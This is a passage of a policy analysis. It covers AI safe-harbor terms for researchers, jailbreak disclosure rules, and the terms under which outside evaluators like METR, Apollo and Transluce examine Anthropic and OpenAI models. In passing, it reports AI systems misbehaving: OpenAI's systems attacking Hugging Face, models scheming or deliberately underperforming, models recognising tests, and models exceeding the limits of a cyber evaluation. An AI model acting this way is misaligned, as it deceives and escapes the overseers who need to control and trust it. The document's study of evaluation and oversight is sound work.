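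| Can the company withdraw protection later? | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not specified; the guidance on security research rules out retroactive removal |
| Does it cover safety flaws? | Yes, including outputs the usage policy forbids | Yes, with trustworthiness flaws | Yes, as "unintended outcomes" |
| Does it protect accounts? | Yes, through a separate technical safe harbor | Yes, against punitive bans | No |
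| May researchers publish? | Yes, after an agreed period, usually 90 days | Yes, after giving the company a chance to fix the flaw | Not addressed; depends on the program's own rules |

HackerOne explains the first two points in its documentation. If a company and a researcher disagree about whether research was done in good faith, they should try to resolve it and otherwise look to common best practices. Once protection applies to research, the company should not threaten to withdraw that protection over a later disagreement. These are good rules, and the first answers the campaign's complaint about "sole discretion". But HackerOne wrote both about security research, and neither is in the AI statement that a company adopts. A court might use them to interpret the statement, but a researcher could not cite them as part of it.

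The loss of account protection is the largest step back from the 2024 proposal. The exemption from the terms of service might help a researcher argue that a suspension was unjustified, but the company does not promise to leave the account open, hear an appeal or restore access. This omission matters much more for a chatbot than in the tradition of security research on which HackerOne built its text, where the tester often needs no account or can easily open another.

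A short promise not to suspend or close researchers' accounts would not have been unusual. In its disclosure policy, Walmart promises not to sue researchers who follow the policy "or suspend or terminate the accounts of" those researchers. The policy covers only security flaws, but an AI developer could use the same words.

Because the standard wording does not cover publication, one program could allow it after 90 days and another never, and both could display the same HackerOne badge. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) quotes the terms of Anthropic's jailbreak bounty, which forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks, even "resolved ones", outside the program without express consent. HackerOne's AI statement would not override such a rule, because it promises only to lift restrictions in the terms of service and usage policy.

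### Who has adopted it

HackerOne named no adopters of the text at launch or in its documentation. No AI developer appears to have announced that it has enabled the text, and there is no public count of the programs that have. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic, General Motors, Goldman Sachs and other well-known customers, but only as users of its services.

HackerOne's default settings make low adoption of its AI safe harbor likely. The company turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in every new program, and customers who do not want it have to contact the company. The AI version stays off until the customer selects "Yes (Recommended)". But a customer who has turned it on needs HackerOne's help to turn it off, which makes a hasty withdrawal less likely.

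Participating companies can display a badge on their program page. HackerOne predicts that researchers will favor programs with the badge, and that customers and perhaps regulators will come to expect it. It also compares standard safe harbors to Creative Commons licenses, which people can recognize without rereading the legal text. The comparison is only partly reasonable, because adopting the AI safe harbor does not change a program's scope. A researcher who sees the badge still has to check whether the company has listed its model.

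HackerOne's description of the older text as "widely adopted" is a reason not to take such predictions at face value. The makers of pwnkit found the security safe harbor in 171 of the 590 programs, or 29%, more than three years after HackerOne introduced it. This count also has weaknesses. pwnkit is a tool for automated security testing, and its makers have not released the underlying data and could count only the programs visible to one researcher's account. They did not count the AI version, and even a proper count of it would need a different denominator, because many of the 590 organizations may have no AI system worth testing.

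HackerOne also claimed that its new text "removes that friction", meaning the legal doubt that slows AI testing. It offered no evidence from researchers or programs, and there had been almost no time to gather any because it made the claim on launch day. The best evidence so far suggests that the doubt remains. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that probing for harmful outputs still violated developers' usage policies, and that safe harbors "may not clearly apply" because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security channels. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many leading developers before release, so he has more contacts at these companies than most researchers.

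The most systematic study, *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), predates HackerOne's text. It examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. A safe harbor section appeared in 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not.

However, a safe harbor section does not necessarily protect research on model behavior. Piao and colleagues found that the policies treated model extraction, an attack on the company's own property, as in scope 90% of the time, but harmful outputs only 45%, jailbreaks 27% and hallucinations 17%. HackerOne's definition covers all of these subjects, but most companies that adopted it would also have to change their scope before researchers could rely on the protection.

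No law pushes companies to adopt such wording. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed bills from seven US states, including four that had become law, and found no safe harbor for good-faith security research in any of them. According to the review, a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has another reason to block suspicious requests, and most of the bills give it no reason to check whether the user had permission. The review concerns people who use an AI model to test other systems, but the same pressure could affect people who test the model itself.

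### Other texts a company could use

Disclose.io, a nonprofit project that Ellis co-founded, publishes a free clause called *Safe Harbor*, which any organization can copy without being a HackerOne customer. It authorizes the research, rules out claims over bypassing technical controls, and waives conflicting terms. Unlike the 2024 text and HackerOne's AI statement, it also commits the organization not to take legal action over "accidental, good-faith violations" of the policy, so a tester who misread the scope would keep some protection.

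The clause covers only "vulnerability research" and "security research". A developer could extend it to model behavior by changing a few words. Ellis argued in a post for Bugcrowd that AI needs its own safe harbor, with clear rules of engagement and protection from liability, but the post does not include draft wording.

Individual companies have mostly limited their safe harbors to security research. IBM (2025) defines good-faith research as testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", in a manner designed to avoid harm to individuals, the public "and IBM". The inclusion of IBM is worrying, because a company could regard bad publicity as harm. Meta's bug bounty terms are more generous, since they explicitly authorize research under the CFAA and waive conflicting terms, but they too authorize only tests of "the security" of Meta's products.

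Anthropic has gone further in letting researchers publish one kind of flaw. In 2026 it set up a channel for reporting jailbreaks that make its Fable 5 model help with cyberattacks, after an alleged jailbreak led the US government to suspend access to the model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, though it does pay for jailbreaks that produce help with biological or chemical weapons. Only people accepted into that program can submit those, and they have to sign a confidentiality agreement first.

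## Outside evaluators working by agreement with developers

By late 2026, a few outside groups could examine unreleased models and the records of how developers had trained them, which was far more access than the 2024 letter had called for. But developers chose these groups and gave them access by contract, while the letter had called for protecting anyone who followed the rules.

### From testing before release to working inside the company

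Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let selected outside assessors test its models before release. It published its usual terms in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In the contract excerpts it released, the agreement's own terms were confidential, so an assessor might need permission even to describe the conditions of the work. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and no payment depends on the results.

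METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard confidentiality agreement. METR saw the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working toward an answer, which ordinary users do not see. Its post on the results opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post (METR, 2026). Earlier that year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of AI agents used inside the companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

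In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators more access, after OpenAI's AI systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the details alarmed researchers and the public. Anthropic said it would bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies have since signed agreements, on quite different terms.

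### Anthropic's agreements with METR and Accenture

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own risk assessments. Anthropic may redact any non-public information from them, but METR may disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

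The first results came out on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but still have to trust METR's judgment of it.

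Anthropic controlled the evidence, but METR was free to disagree with the company's conclusions. In a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, published the same day as the report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is well placed to meet the financial part of this standard because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

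In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Accenture is too large to depend on one partner, but it earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so a report that damaged trust in AI models could hurt its sales. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

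### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The first assessments cover alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and the safeguards on models during training and internal use. The table is based on the evaluators' announcements and on OpenAI's descriptions, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training.

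| Evaluator | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones; relevant training data and test results; monitoring systems; some staff |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, which Goodfire analyzes with its own software |
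| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards; a second assessment, agreed only provisionally, covers monitoring | Checkpoints from that run, records of the model's behavior, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which is earning a reward without doing the task as intended | A handful of models, including at least one used only internally; selected tests; many transcripts; safety documents |

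Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks of access from early December, and OpenAI must approve each staff member after checking for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will list what Transluce requested and what OpenAI refused.

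Transluce has editorial control over that report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models the public knows least about. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving OpenAI's researchers, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but not the public. The committee also hears disputes about access and redactions.

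Apollo Research, which specializes in testing whether models scheme against their developers, has six people and four months for the work. It plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

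If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a weekend, Apollo could check for the gap in any logs it could access, or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If neither worked, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited the conclusions, but it could not describe the gap.

Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to make improvements. It will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work but welcomed the extra help for OpenAI.

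### The dispute over employee-like access

Several of the people involved say that none of this amounts to the access Altman promised. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx valued conversations with employees because they can tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed.

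Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee who wanted to raise a concern privately would therefore have little reason to go to an embedded evaluator. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

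By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were disagreeing in public about the scope of the work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described a project covering training, testing and internal use. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, now said OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterization, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

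OpenAI's announcement had promised "selected" models and "relevant" training data for the first stage, wording that fits both readings. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the agreement. They know about the dispute because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. If the contract had made its own terms confidential, Apollo might have had to finish a much smaller study without saying why it was small.

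### AEF-1 and Transluce's disclosure policy

Evaluators have started to write their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find, so readers can check in advance how an evaluator will handle them.

Transluce will also use AEF-1 to document its working conditions at OpenAI. If other evaluators do the same, readers can more easily compare their reports and notice when one team had much less freedom than another. But documenting the conditions does not ensure they are good, and a standard for evaluators cannot force a developer to grant access.

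Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026, is an example of what requirement 5.4 produces. It treats two kinds of flaw differently:

- **Security vulnerabilities** are reproducible, widely agreed to be undesirable, open to harmful use in the near term, and fixable by a specific and feasible change. They include a small number of severe safeguard weaknesses, such as jailbreaks that work on almost any request. Transluce generally tells the developer first, then publishes within 60 days unless both sides agree to wait and the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem.
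- **Behavioral flaws** include flattery, manipulation, hate speech and bad responses to people in a mental health crisis. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public.

Deciding case by case when to disclose a flaw is sensible if the developer cannot quickly fix it. If a chatbot tends to flatter its users and nobody knows how to stop it, a fixed delay before disclosure mainly keeps customers from learning about the problem and choosing another chatbot. Transluce may still withhold details that would mostly help people do harm, such as how to make a dangerous pathogen.

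The policy also gives developers a reason to adopt a safe harbor. Advance notice gives companies time to prepare for unfavorable findings, and Transluce may refuse it to a company that does not offer a safe harbor in a reasonable disclosure policy or that has a pattern of retaliating against researchers.

But an evaluator's policy only states its own intentions. If a developer's safe harbor required 90 days of silence and Transluce published after 60, it could lose the legal protection. Binding agreements also override Transluce's policy, and under them it promises only to follow the spirit of its usual rules. At OpenAI, the contract determines what Transluce can publish about an internal model. Transluce is freest to publish when it tests a released product without an agreement.

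### Whether access leads to evidence, and evidence to action

Commentators questioned the new arrangements almost immediately. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published on the legal site Just Security, Aswad (2026) asked whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. METR's first report leaves the answer uncertain, because Anthropic chose the evaluator and removed most of the best evidence, but METR published conclusions that the company did not fully share.

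Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised a different problem, which is how to make the results of this access useful. An evaluator can read thousands of internal documents and still not know what they show. METR had this difficulty at Anthropic, where much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and the company's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it. More access would not necessarily have helped, because the science of measuring how much AI speeds up research is immature. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

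Apollo warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that even with good access, the evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions about developing AI.

The best evidence on that point comes from Stephen Casper and three co-authors, in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026). They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models. The team then narrowed these down:

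1. It classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own published safety frameworks.
2. Of these, 179 met the team's criteria for significant risk.
3. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the team found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. A company that quietly fixed a problem, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would look the same in this count as one that did nothing. The 86% is therefore better read as the share of serious findings for which the public cannot tell whether the company acted.

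That is still a serious failing, because an evaluation is supposed to let people outside the company know whether a risk is under control. Governments did little to make up for it. The team found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 hazards, but binding action in only one case. It recommended formal procedures for response and follow-up, modeled on the oversight of industries such as drugs, transportation and finance.

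Companies could publish how they respond to evaluators' recommendations without waiting for a regulator. OpenAI says it published which recommendations it adopted, and why it rejected the others, after outside experts reviewed its tests of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. A similar list after every evaluation would make a study like Casper's much easier to interpret.

### Why developers choose their evaluators

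Developers have good reasons for not opening their internal systems to everyone. Anthropic argues that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, while other information, such as how much computing power it uses, is commercially sensitive. Because it cannot publish this material, it shows it to a few evaluators who can report their conclusions. Some evaluators also need models without the usual safeguards, and an unvetted user could do real damage with one. OpenAI has given such models to groups that test for cyberattack and biological weapons capabilities.

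Even experienced evaluators have security problems. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached any sensitive information. OpenAI reported that during a cyber evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute that summer, models from OpenAI and another developer in some cases went beyond the limits of the test. If this can happen at a government institute, a developer can reasonably ask about an evaluator's precautions before sharing an unreleased model with it.

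Limited resources are another reason. The gpt-oss work required large experiments on infrastructure that few organizations outside the major developers have, so OpenAI asked the outside experts to check its methods instead of repeating the tests. Engineers also spend time explaining internal systems to each new team, which limits how many teams a company can host.

These arguments are strong reasons to restrict access to training records and unprotected models. They are much weaker reasons to refuse a safe harbor, because a person who tests a released chatbot through an ordinary account receives no secrets and needs no workspace at the company. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) said its member companies arrange outside assessments "where appropriate". That leaves the decision with the developer, which is reasonable when evaluators work inside the company, but the letter's signers were asking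 for protection for people who already had accounts.

The choice of evaluators also fits the letter's warning about favoritism. Apollo and METR had both worked with OpenAI before it selected them for the embedded program. Their experience is a legitimate qualification, and Apollo's public complaint suggests that it is still willing to criticize. But a new group cannot easily gain that experience without being invited, and a group that wants to be invited back has a reason to be careful about what it writes.

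### What each kind of access can find

Some problems are visible only from inside the company. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A developer may also use a model internally for months before releasing it. An outside tester cannot learn by chatting with the model whether the developer monitors all of that use or how it responds to alarms.

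Embedded evaluators may also be better able to catch a model that behaves well only because it recognizes a test. OpenAI says that access to the chain of thought has helped assessors identify models that were deliberately underperforming or scheming, which the models' answers alone might not have revealed. Training records could show whether the company had accidentally rewarded such behavior. With enough transcripts, evaluators could estimate how often it happens, which outsiders usually cannot do.

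Outsiders are better placed to test the product that people use. Developers often keep changing a model's safeguards until its release, and an evaluator with early access may never see the final version. This happened to the UK's AI Security Institute with GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test whether the final safeguards worked, which left the public relying on OpenAI's own tests. After release, anyone with an account could in principle test the safeguards, but trying to get past them may break the usage policy.

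Outsiders can also study subjects that no developer has commissioned. OpenAI's first four assessments all concern alignment, safeguards or monitoring, so they do not cover questions such as whether an image generator copies film characters or whether a chatbot gives worse advice in Hmong than in English. An outsider who finds such a problem can publish the prompts and answers without a redaction review, and other people can repeat the test through their own accounts. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the evidence METR saw there in this way.

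Transluce wrote that embedded assessments "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency, accountability, and oversight", and that it would keep supporting efforts to widen access for other researchers. Its agreement with OpenAI does not cover a graduate student who tests the same released model from home.
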